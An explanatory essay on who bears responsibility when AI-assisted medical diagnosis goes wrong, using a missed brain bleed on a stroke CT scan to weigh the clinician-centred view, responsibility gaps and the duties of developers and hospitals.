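# Clinician responsibility for AI-assisted diagnosis and the role of medical training

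## How AI enters a diagnosis and what it means to be responsible for one

Diagnostic AI is software, trained on data or text, that suggests, flags or ranks diagnoses. Some tools mark suspicious areas on a scan or move urgent cases up the queue, and others propose explanations for a patient's symptoms. In nearly all current uses, a clinician (a doctor or other licensed professional who makes or signs a diagnosis) reviews the output and signs the result. If the result is wrong and a patient is harmed, those who might have to answer for it include the clinician, the hospital that bought the software and the company that built it.

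Diagnostic errors were common long before diagnostic AI existed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an estimate that these errors affect about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, or some 12 million people a year. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has now received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in the review.

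### Where the software sits in the work

The lightest form of assistance is flagging, or triage. The software analyses a scan soon after the patient leaves the scanner and, if it detects a suspected abnormality, alerts the team or moves the scan to the top of the reading list. The radiologist then reads the scan as usual. In one trial at four stroke centres, automated detection of a blocked large artery, together with secure group messaging, allowed teams to start clot removal about 11 minutes earlier.

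When AI acts as a second reader, it contributes to the finding itself. During a colonoscopy, the software highlights possible growths on the live video while the endoscopist steers the camera. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026) calls this role a "second observer". The best-tested example is breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

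Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work from a written case instead of an image. A doctor enters the history, examination findings and test results, and the model returns a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons. This list is harder to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can inspect a flagged region in moments, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis unaided. In a trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking the model's reasoning may explain why access to it made so little difference, but this has not been tested.

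AI that drafts reports falls between these uses. In June 2026, the radiology software company Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted "breakthrough" status to its system for drafting chest X-ray reports, which a radiologist would then edit and approve (Aidoc, 2026). This status speeds up a device's review but does not permit its sale.

Autonomous diagnostic AI produces a result that people act on without a clinician reviewing that case. The established example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, one system detected 87.2% of those with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked its results at the point of care. Researchers are now working out how to judge whether software could also clear some mammograms alone, as in *A novel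 statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), but this use remains a proposal.

Using AI to flag images or give them a second reading is ordinary practice in 2026, but there is only indirect evidence of how common it is. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises an analysis of 1,430 FDA authorisations of AI devices, which found that 76.5% came through the agency's radiology panel and that 331 dated from 2025. Authorisation lets a hospital buy a device but doesn't show whether anyone uses it. The company Aidoc reports that it reaches nearly 2,000 hospitals, but this is its own figure. Payment also varies by country. Japan reimburses AI-assisted detection in endoscopy nationally, while US Medicare has no universal payment for it in colonoscopy.

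Far fewer physicians use AI for diagnosis than use it at work overall. The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,700 physicians in January and February 2026, and *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that 81% used AI professionally. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that only 17% used it for "assistive diagnosis", compared with 39% for summaries of research and standards of care. The 17% could include physicians who used imaging tools as well as those who used chatbots.

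### A head scan in a suspected stroke

A patient arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and sudden weakness on one side. The cause may be a clot blocking an artery in the brain or a burst vessel, and the symptoms alone do not reliably show which. A clot-dissolving drug given quickly can save brain tissue if the cause is a clot, but if it is a bleed, the drug can make the bleeding worse and kill the patient. The hospital therefore takes a CT scan of the head. Software checks the scan for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), a radiologist reports the scan, and the stroke team relies on the report to decide whether to give the drug. Suppose the patient has a small bleed, but the software does not flag it, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the team gives the drug.

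How far the radiologist should have relied on the software depends on its error rates. In an illustrative run of 2,000 scans, 100 show a bleed. The software flags 90% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the scans without one unflagged (its specificity).

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
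| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Two other rates matter more to the person reading the output. The false discovery rate is the share of positive flags that are wrong (95 of 185, or about 51%). The false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong (10 of 1,815, or about 0.55%).

It may seem odd that software with 95% specificity raises more false flags than true ones. The reason is that bleeds are rare, so a small error rate applies to a very large group of healthy scans. If *p* is the share of scans with a bleed, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

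$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{(1-Sp)(1-p)}{(1-Sp)(1-p) + Se \cdot p}$$

$$\text{false omission rate} = \frac{(1-Se)\,p}{(1-Se)\,p + Sp\,(1-p)}$$

If 15% of scans show bleeds instead of 5%, the same software's false discovery rate drops to about 24% and its false omission rate rises to about 1.8%. A hospital therefore can't assume that rates measured at another hospital with a different mix of patients will apply to its own.

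The invented figures are close to measured ones. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of commercial systems in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. The invented figures are also close to those researchers gave mock jurors in an experiment on a missed brain bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the jurors were told of a 1% false omission rate and a 50% false discovery rate.

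An average hides large differences between products, though. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, where 4.5% of patients had a bleed. All three had regulatory clearance, but their sensitivity ranged from 61% to 90%. In the terms used here, their false discovery rates ranged from about 20% to 49% and their false omission rates from 0.5% to 1.8%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* (2026), a systematic review of the wider literature, rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

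### When to overrule it

In the example, a radiologist who sees nothing on a flagged scan has reason to look again, more slowly, because the flag raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 49% before anyone looks at the image. About half of all flags are still wrong, and overruling those is correct. A radiologist who never overruled the software would report 95 bleeds that do not exist, and some of those patients would lose a treatment they needed.

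The Stockholm data give a rough idea of how useful that second look is. The first reader, usually a trainee working without AI, missed 24 bleeds. The best of the three AI systems detected 17 of them and raised 39 false alarms across the whole set. So of the scans that the system flagged and the first reader had called clear, at least 17 out of at most 56 contained a bleed, or roughly three in ten. Järlevi and colleagues add that human readers could often dismiss the false alarms easily, since many came from normal anatomy or imaging artefacts. If a reader can't easily dismiss a flag, the chance that it marks a real bleed is therefore higher than three in ten.

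Radiologists seldom learn whether they were right to overrule the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used follow-up scans as a partial check in another emergency, pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. When radiologists had rejected the software's positive flag and the patient later had another scan, radiologist and software both found a clot on 30.8% of the later scans. Clots can form or dissolve between scans, so this does not prove that the earlier rejections were mistakes.

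Unflagged scans pose a different problem. Only about one in 180 contains a bleed, so the absence of a flag is good evidence that a scan is clear, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a bleed that the radiologist can see. Finding the ten bleeds among the 1,815 unflagged scans requires reading every scan properly. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) tested a monitoring system that warns radiologists when a bleed detector's output may be wrong. When 5% of scans contained bleeds, rechecking flagged scans after a warning improved accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For unflagged scans, the gains outweighed the false alarms only when 30% of scans contained bleeds. Rechecking after a warning is therefore easier to justify for flagged scans, but the fatal error in the stroke case comes from an unflagged one.

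A full human reading still catches much of what the software misses. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a prospective study at several hospitals, radiologists detected all 45 bleeds that the software missed, and the software detected all 12 that radiologists missed. Radiologists and software can catch each other's misses in this way only if their readings stay separate.

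Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, threatens the separation. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support, and in an experiment with mammograms it appeared in radiologists at every level of experience. In the stroke case, it could lead a radiologist to report a bleed because the software had drawn a box around something, or to skim a scan because the software had drawn nothing. Agreement with the software is not in itself a sign of bias, since a radiologist can read the whole scan properly and reach the same answer.

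Radiologists do not control all of these conditions. The developer sets the threshold at which the tool flags a suspected finding, and lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) explains that the team behind one triage tool made this trade-off deliberately, accepting lower specificity because it wanted a tool for ruling out bleeds.

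### Five senses of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for the missed bleed can mean asking about causes, fault, money or duties. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) starts from a list of kinds of responsibility by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The list covers causality, accountability, liability, praise and blame, and the duties that come with social roles. A slightly adapted version applies to the CT case as follows.

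- Causal responsibility means having contributed to the harm. The software's miss, the radiologist's report and the team's decision to inject the drug all contributed.
- Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach for it. The radiologist may deserve it for skimming a scan with an obvious bleed, and hardly deserves it if the bleed was all but invisible.
- Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. The radiologist owes the patient's family an explanation of the report even if nobody thinks the radiologist did wrong.
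- Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Depending on the country's law and the facts, it may fall on the radiologist, the hospital or the software company.
- Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to take care that things go well, as distinct from blame after they go wrong. The radiologist meets it by reading unflagged scans in full, and the hospital by measuring how many bleeds the software misses among its own patients.

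These responsibilities can fall on different people. A hospital may pay compensation for the actions of a radiologist whom nobody blames, and a company may have heavy forward-looking duties for a product that played no part in this patient's death. Some duties are beyond any single clinician. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time, for example, cannot work out a false omission rate. Sánchez points to a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, a failure that routine use had not exposed.

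Software can be a cause of a diagnosis, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be responsible for one. Some count autonomous artificial agents as moral agents even though they have no minds. Verdicchio and Perin reject this because they hold that responsibility requires awareness of one's own capacity to decide, which software lacks. They also worry that, in practice, blaming the machine would let the people behind it escape blame. If their argument is right, only people and organisations can be responsible for a diagnosis, but it does not establish which of them are.

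There are three competing views on who is responsible for an AI-assisted diagnosis. The first is that the clinician who signs the diagnosis is responsible for the whole decision, including the AI's contribution. The second is that some AI errors create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions for blame. The third is that developers and hospitals should be liable, because otherwise the clinician becomes a liability sink, someone who absorbs the legal consequences of faults in a system they do not control.

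## The view that the clinician answers for the whole decision

According to this view, the radiologist who reports no bleed answers for the whole report, even though the software missed the bleed too. The software is a source of information, like a blood test, and the person who signs must be able to justify how they used it. The view is mainly about accountability. Verdicchio and Perin, for example, write that the doctor takes moral responsibility for the final decision, "although not always the legal" one. Someone can hold this view and still think the hospital or the developer should pay compensation.

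Many researchers take this position. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 27 discussed accountability and 13 left responsibility with the clinician. This is weak evidence that the view is right, because the studies rarely tested anything about accountability. Some of the papers based the view on the current limits of AI's reliability and explainability, a reason that would weaken as the software improved. The philosophical arguments for the view would still apply to very accurate software.

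### Why software cannot answer for a diagnosis

Verdicchio and Perin adopt compatibilism about free will, the position that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. They argue that if responsibility required choices without prior causes, nobody would be responsible for anything, because nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shaped them. On their account, a person is responsible if they can understand a rule and let it guide them, and if nothing exceptional prevents them from following it. A radiologist who reads slowly because she knows that a missed bleed can kill meets this standard.

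Verdicchio and Perin exclude software by also requiring self-awareness. Without this further requirement, software might seem to qualify too, since developers can train a program to follow rules and adjust after errors. They base the requirement on the purpose of blame, arguing that blame and punishment can discourage future wrongdoing only if the wrongdoer and everyone else can recognise the act as the wrongdoer's own. A bleed detector cannot recognise a missed bleed as its own doing, and reprimanding it would mean nothing to anyone. A hospital can switch the detector off or have the developer retrain it, but that removes a danger, as repairing faulty brakes does, without holding anyone to account.

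Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, reach the same conclusion by looking at what clinicians do. They describe three responsibilities that software cannot bear:

- Epistemic responsibility is the duty to justify applying general knowledge to a particular person. Software can estimate the probability of a bleed, but someone has to explain why that probability justifies giving or withholding a drug from this patient.
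- Relational responsibility is the duty to respond to the patient as a suffering person who is asking for help.
- Phronetic responsibility, from the Greek word for practical wisdom, is the duty to judge what to do in a case that the general rules do not quite fit, including when to set a standard protocol aside.

Even if all of this is correct, it excludes only the software from responsibility. The engineers who chose the detector's threshold are moral agents, and so are the managers who bought it and decided how many scans each radiologist must read in a shift. To conclude that the radiologist is responsible for everything, one must also assume that nobody else should answer for contributing to the error. This assumption is easy to overlook. *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era* (Tomlin, 2023) quotes a hospital ethicist, Virginia Bartlett, who places responsibility on the people who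 make AI as well as on those who use it, but the line under the article's headline mentions only clinicians.

Verdicchio and Perin's own example shows how many people can contribute to a missed diagnosis. They consider software for detecting malformations of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and list eight ways a malformation could be missed. The scanner might malfunction, or the program that cleans up the image might remove the abnormality. Adjusting the image to match a standard brain might hide it. The researchers who defined a normal corpus callosum might have left out the feature that the disease alters, or the classifying software might fail. Software based on deep learning, which learns its own patterns from labelled examples, could also fail because its settings were poorly chosen or its training data contained no examples of the disease.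 Only one of the eight is the clinician's own mistake, dismissing a correct warning. The other seven faults arise before the clinician sees the result.

Verdicchio and Perin accept that the people behind these faults share responsibility. The best reply on their behalf is that this does not reduce the clinician's responsibility, because two people can each be fully answerable for the same death. The clinician also has an opportunity that nobody else has to reject the result before anyone acts on it. The developer of the bleed detector may know that it misses one bleed in ten, but not that it has missed one in this patient, whose scan is on the radiologist's screen.

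This reply is convincing when the radiologist could have seen the bleed, but much weaker when the scanner failed to record it, because the radiologist then had no opportunity to see it. Verdicchio and Perin themselves say that when the AI is wrong, the doctor's share of responsibility depends on whether the doctor could have recognised the error and how recklessly the doctor acted. With that limit, the clinician still has to explain the whole decision but deserves blame for only some of the errors that can occur in it.

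### The promise to the patient

The argument from trust gives a more direct reason to single out the clinician. Omeljančiuk and colleagues take it from Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher who held that medicine's purpose of helping the sick gives it moral rules of its own.

The argument starts from the dependence of sick people on clinicians, who know more than they do and whose work they cannot check. Clinicians respond with what Pellegrino called the "act of profession", a public promise to use their knowledge for the patient's good. Patients rely on that promise when they agree to be examined and treated. Software cannot make such a promise, so a clinician who lets software settle the diagnosis remains bound by the promise and still owes the patient an answer for what happened.

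Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. In the stroke case, the bleed detector helps with the first, and software could help with the second by listing treatments. The third depends partly on what the patient values, such as how much risk of death they would accept for a better chance of regaining their speech. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that only a person who has taken on the patient's care can answer this third question.

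Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that if good evidence shows a tool reduces errors in a particular task, a clinician who declines to use it without justification fails in their professional duty. This duty requires clinicians to consult the tool, but not to replace their own judgement with its output.

The argument gives good reason to think that someone who promised to help should explain a bad outcome. It gives less reason to blame them, because clinicians promise skill and loyalty, and no honest clinician promises that every diagnosis will be correct. The argument also fits some clinicians better than others. A patient who arrives by ambulance with a suspected stroke has not chosen a radiologist and will probably never meet the one who reads the scan. If trust depends on a face-to-face encounter, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues believe, the person who owes the patient an answer may be the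 stroke doctor at the bedside, who saw the radiologist's report but perhaps not the software's output. The patient also trusts the hospital to provide competent staff and working equipment. So the argument supports the claim that some clinician must answer to the patient, but not always that it must be the one who signed the diagnosis.

### A reason to check

The remaining, practical argument is that when many people contribute to a diagnosis, each can assume somebody else has checked it. The developer expects a radiologist to review every result, the hospital expects the developer to have tested the product, and a busy radiologist may count on both. If one person knows they will have to justify the final diagnosis, they have a reason to look for errors, and the patient knows whom to ask.

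Verdicchio and Perin develop a version of this argument from what they call the principle of confidence. People who take part in a shared activity may trust the others to do their jobs properly, without monitoring them, unless there are clear signs that something is wrong. A surgeon, for example, can leave the anaesthetic to the anaesthetist but must act if the patient starts to wake. Applied to diagnosis, the principle lets a doctor normally rely on a tool that its developer has tested and certified. The doctor must step in when someone uses the tool for an unauthorised purpose, when there are serious and specific doubts about its reliability, or when its results differ markedly from what the doctor has come to expect. Verdicchio and Perin hope that this duty to contradict the software will discourage blind acceptance, but they do not test whether it does.

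The principle works poorly for missed findings, because the only sign of the error is the bleed itself. Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that a doctor has to examine a result before noticing that it is wrong. They conclude that confidence in systems whose reasoning users cannot follow would be imprudent, and that it may be better to require doctors to reach their own diagnosis whether or not they see signs of a malfunction. Software that reads scans is usually of this kind. For the bleed detector, the duty to step in when something looks wrong therefore becomes a duty to read every scan in full.

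That is a defensible rule, but it gives up much of the time that AI could save. Making one person answerable also has a limit, because the radiologist has a reason to catch a poor detector's misses but cannot make it miss less often. The developer could, and the same reasoning about incentives suggests that the developer should answer for the detector's error rate. Strong and colleagues make a related warning that the clinician's responsibility can become a default legal position that does not, by itself, prevent predictable failures.

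### What medical regulators expect

Regulators in the United States have largely adopted the clinician-centred view. In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state agencies that license and discipline doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). According to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), the guidance holds physicians accountable for how they apply AI and for the outcomes of its use, and recommends that they use AI only to supplement their own decisions. According to Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, the doctor remains responsible even when a hospital or another employer supplied the AI.

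The guidance is not binding, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, but it matters because FSMB's member boards have the power to regulate doctors. At least one board has since taken a similar position. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) sets out what the board expects of its licensees "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice".

Doctors can learn from these statements what their regulators may ask of them. The statements are weaker evidence about who ought to answer for an error, because medical boards naturally write rules about the people they can discipline, and they have authority over doctors but not over software companies. A board that investigates a missed bleed can restrict the radiologist's licence, but it cannot make the developer change the detector's threshold.

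The rules also assume that a doctor is involved in each case. In May 2026, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations on regulating AI in medical practice, especially tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. It noted that companies are testing how far AI can go in diagnosis and prescribing. If autonomous diagnostic AI clears a scan that no clinician reviews, no signature shows who should answer for the diagnosis. A regulator could assign responsibility to the doctor who ordered the scan or the one who chose to deploy the software, but neither made the diagnosis.

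### What clinicians and patients think

Health workers in a British study mostly supported the clinician-centred view, but many did not think that clinicians should answer alone. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports individual interviews with 25 staff and focus groups with 15 others at one NHS trust in the West Midlands of England. Of the 40 participants, 28 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 held both opinions. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked about a case where the AI's advice was wrong: "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

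The study provides limited evidence of what doctors think. Its demographic table lists 28 clinicians, but only six were doctors and 17 were scientists or laboratory technicians. Another passage gives the number of clinicians as 20. About a third of the participants discussed operational tools, such as bed-management dashboards, rather than diagnosis.

The interviews revealed a practical difficulty with asking one person to explain everything. Clinicians worried that the AI's logs did not feed into the trust's process for investigating serious incidents. A radiologist under investigation might then have to explain a decision without a record of what the software had displayed. Participants also wanted bodies such as the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, to clarify doctors' professional and legal responsibilities when they act on an AI recommendation.

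Patients spoke more firmly in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium. The researchers surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer about a hypothetical tool that would help decide whether a patient needed a biopsy. Twenty-three would want AI tools used in their diagnosis, 23 were unsure and five would not. About half of the 28 who were unsure or unwilling rated accountability for errors as a high concern. The researchers then held focus groups and interviews with 16 patients and interviewed 11 physicians.

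The patients consistently wanted a physician to be responsible. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." They were also more willing to accept errors by physicians than by AI, and they linked this to having an identifiable person who could explain what had happened. This supports the factual part of the argument from trust, since these patients relied on a person and wanted that person to answer to them. But much of what they wanted was an explanation, which a physician can give without being to blame for the error.

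These findings may not generalise widely. The patients came from a single hospital, only four of the 51 surveyed said AI had played a part in their own diagnosis, and most already trusted the healthcare system. Koshmanova and colleagues add that the way they asked about responsibility may have encouraged answers focused on physicians.

The Belgian physicians agreed that responsibility stayed with them, but they objected that they did not control how the tools were designed or worked. One radiologist said AI was not worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and take responsibility, and would have preferred developers to take that responsibility. Another said AI had not reduced the time spent looking at scans, and described pressure to adopt it for fear of being left behind.

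Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who defend the clinician's central role, accept part of this objection. They argue that it makes no sense to hold clinicians accountable for following AI advice they had no power to refuse. The Belgian radiologists could presumably reject any single result, so they may formally have had that power. But Omeljančiuk and colleagues also describe reading software that moves straight to the next case when the radiologist accepts a finding and requires a written justification when the radiologist disagrees. A radiologist with a long list of scans to finish can still overrule that software, but doing so takes longer than agreeing with it.

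## The view that some AI errors leave no one to blame

Those who hold clinicians responsible for AI-assisted diagnoses accept that a radiologist deserves no blame for a bleed she could not have seen. The developer might be to blame instead for choosing a poor threshold, or the hospital for buying a poor product. But both may also have acted reasonably. Some philosophers conclude that certain AI errors leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame for the harm.

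### Control and knowledge

Matthias (2004) first stated the argument in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the result, and therefore controls the machine and is responsible for what it does. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

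Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. Engineers do not write the rules that a neural network follows. The network adjusts a large set of numerical weights as it works through examples, and nobody can read from the weights what it has learned. Its maker can try it on test cases but cannot say in advance what it will do with every new one. The argument then runs as follows:

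1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
2. For some errors of a learning system, the maker, the buyer and the user all lacked that control or that knowledge.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those errors.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the term "culpable ignorance" for cases in which someone should have known better. A radiologist who misses a bleed because she never opened the scan is still to blame, even though she did not know about the bleed. The same work generally holds the treating clinician responsible, except for faults in the technology that the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered.

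Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers intended it for places without an experienced pathologist and made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the program wrongly reports cancer in a healthy patient, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmers, who chose the less dangerous kind of error. An expert who checked every result could take responsibility, but he points out that the program exists because no expert is available. The example therefore supports a responsibility gap more directly for autonomous diagnostic AI than for a bleed detector in a hospital with radiologists.

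A later version of the argument covers tools that clinicians do supervise. It holds that physicians cannot explain how an opaque algorithm reached its result, so they do not properly understand the algorithm, and nobody can hold them morally responsible for its mistakes. Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe this argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* but reject it.

The second premise is the weakest step because it is unclear what someone has to foresee. The developer of the bleed detector can foresee its overall miss rate but not each miss. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee against errors, but knowing an error rate can still make someone blameworthy if the risk was unreasonable. A drunk driver, for example, cannot foresee whom he will hit, but he still deserves blame for taking a risk that nobody should take.

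Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, such as a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic by trial and error and has to make mistakes to improve. Sand, Duran and Jongsma (2021) wrote in *Responsibility beyond design* that nobody was then developing medical devices of this kind. If a detector's settings stay fixed after training, its maker and buyer can both test the version that will be used on patients, which leaves fewer errors that nobody could have foreseen.

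### Three missed bleeds

Whether the stroke case contains a gap depends on its details. In each version below, the software does not flag the scan, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the patient dies after receiving the clot-dissolving drug.

Suppose any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The radiologist should then have known it was there, and she had control because she could have rejected the software's result. She deserves blame, so there is no responsibility gap. If the hospital gave her more scans than anyone could read properly, the managers who set her workload deserve some or all of the blame.

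Now suppose the bleed was so faint that few radiologists would have seen it, and this radiologist missed it despite reading the scan carefully. The developer had published the detector's 90% sensitivity, and the hospital had confirmed the figure on its own patients. Nobody deserves blame, but the same thing could happen in a hospital without software if two careful radiologists missed the same faint bleed. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, he says, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

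So AI did not create this gap in responsibility, and a closer look might find someone to blame. The three products in the Stockholm comparison differed widely in how many bleeds they caught. A hospital that bought the weakest product without comparing them might deserve blame for missing a faint bleed that a better product would have flagged.

In the last version, the hospital's scanner produces images that differ slightly from those in the detector's training data. The radiologist would have found the bleed on a second look, but she did not take one because the detector had not flagged the scan. Suppose the detector's sensitivity on this scanner is 60% instead of 90%, while its specificity is still 95%. In 2,000 scans with 100 bleeds, it now misses 40 bleeds instead of ten, and the false omission rate rises from about 0.55% to 2.2%. An unflagged scan is about four times as likely to contain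 a bleed as the radiologist believes. She cannot see this on her screen, and the hospital would notice only that the number of flags had fallen from 185 to 155.

The developer knows which scanners supplied the training images, and the hospital knows which scanner it owns. The developer deserves blame if it concealed the limits of its data, and the hospital does if it ignored limits that the developer disclosed. A gap in responsibility remains only if the developer tested a sensible range of scanners, the hospital tried the software on its own scans, and the images later changed in a way neither could have expected, perhaps after a scanner update. Even then the gap should be temporary, because a hospital that compares the software's results with its radiologists' final reports would eventually discover the problem and could be blamed for ignoring it.

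This version is closest to what Matthias had in mind. A radiologist who moved to an unfamiliar scanner would probably notice that the images looked different and take more care. But the detector gives its usual output, so the people who rely on it have no warning.

### Replies that deny the gap

A common reply traces the error back to people. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) surveys several versions. One compares the machine to a subordinate, whose supervisor can be responsible for the subordinate's work without controlling every act. Another compares it to a trained animal and its owner. By this reasoning, the hospital is responsible for the bleeds the detector misses because it chose to use the detector knowing that it would miss some.

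Matthias anticipated this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for a particular error. The distinction seems right. Choosing an imperfect detector is blameworthy only if the choice was bad, and a hospital whose radiologists find more bleeds with the detector than without it has chosen well. The hospital should be able to justify that choice to the patient's family, but that does not mean anyone deserves blame for the death.

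Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the gap does not exist. Danaher summarizes the argument as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine cannot bear blame, then nobody is a fitting target and it was a mistake to demand a culprit.

This is persuasive for the faint bleed. The family may want someone to blame, but if everyone took proper care, their wish does not show that anything is missing. It is less persuasive for the unfamiliar scanner. *Instrumental Robots* describes the problem as one in which nobody seems responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be. The patient's family could accept that each person acted reasonably and still object that the hospital and the developer had organised the work so that nobody could notice the change, and Tigard's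 dilemma does not answer that objection.

Danaher accepts that gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance, as when a physician can save only one of two patients. Making such a choice is a burden, and delegating it to a machine can ease that burden. He claims only that this is sometimes good. A missed bleed is a poor example, because the radiologist faced no conflict of values and only needed to know whether the scan showed blood. The choice of threshold is closer to what he describes, since it trades missed bleeds against treatment wrongly withheld. But people make that choice before the software analyzes any patient's scan, and they have time to justify it.

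### Explanation and apology without blame

Other philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame and ask what people still owe. Danaher describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes several gaps in responsibility. After a crash, there may be nobody to blame, nobody to explain what happened or nobody to compensate the victim. Before a crash, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm or nobody inclined to take responsibility for what the machines do. These gaps are independent, so a hospital can explain a death and compensate for it even when nobody deserves blame.

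The duty to explain has attracted the most attention. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* credits the philosopher Maximilian Kiener with the idea of answerability, which is much the same as accountability. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* says that people who react to a harm hope for things such as recognition, an apology and a change in future behaviour. A person can provide any of these without having done wrong.

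In the case of the unfamiliar scanner, the radiologist could tell the family that she reported the scan as clear, that the software had not flagged it, and that both were wrong. She could say she is sorry without admitting negligence. Making amends would include reporting the miss so the hospital could recheck other scans from the same machine.

An apology from someone who did nothing wrong could become a convenient substitute for investigating those who did. It is also worth little if nothing changes afterwards. *Find the Gap* addresses this by directing demands for answers at everyone behind a system, including its designers, so that they act more responsibly in future. It quotes Tigard's remark that people often hold others to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past". Tigard denies that the gap exists and *Find the Gap* seeks to bridge it, but they recommend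 much the same thing on this point.

### Whether a clinician must understand the tool

If clinicians owe an explanation, it may seem that they must understand how the software reached its result. They cannot do this for most software that reads scans. Some critics, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, therefore argue that medicine should not use opaque algorithms.

Durán and Jongsma reply that clinicians need good evidence of reliability, not an understanding of the mechanism. They defend computational reliabilism, the position that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence can come from four places:

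- comparisons of the algorithm's output with known solutions and experimental data
- checks that a result does not depend on some quirk of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and using such systems
- the judgement of experts.

They also doubt that explanatory software solves the problem. A heat map, for instance, colours the parts of a scan that supposedly influenced the detector. But another algorithm produces the map, and the radiologist has no more insight into that algorithm than into the detector. She must either trust the map or ask for an explanation of it.

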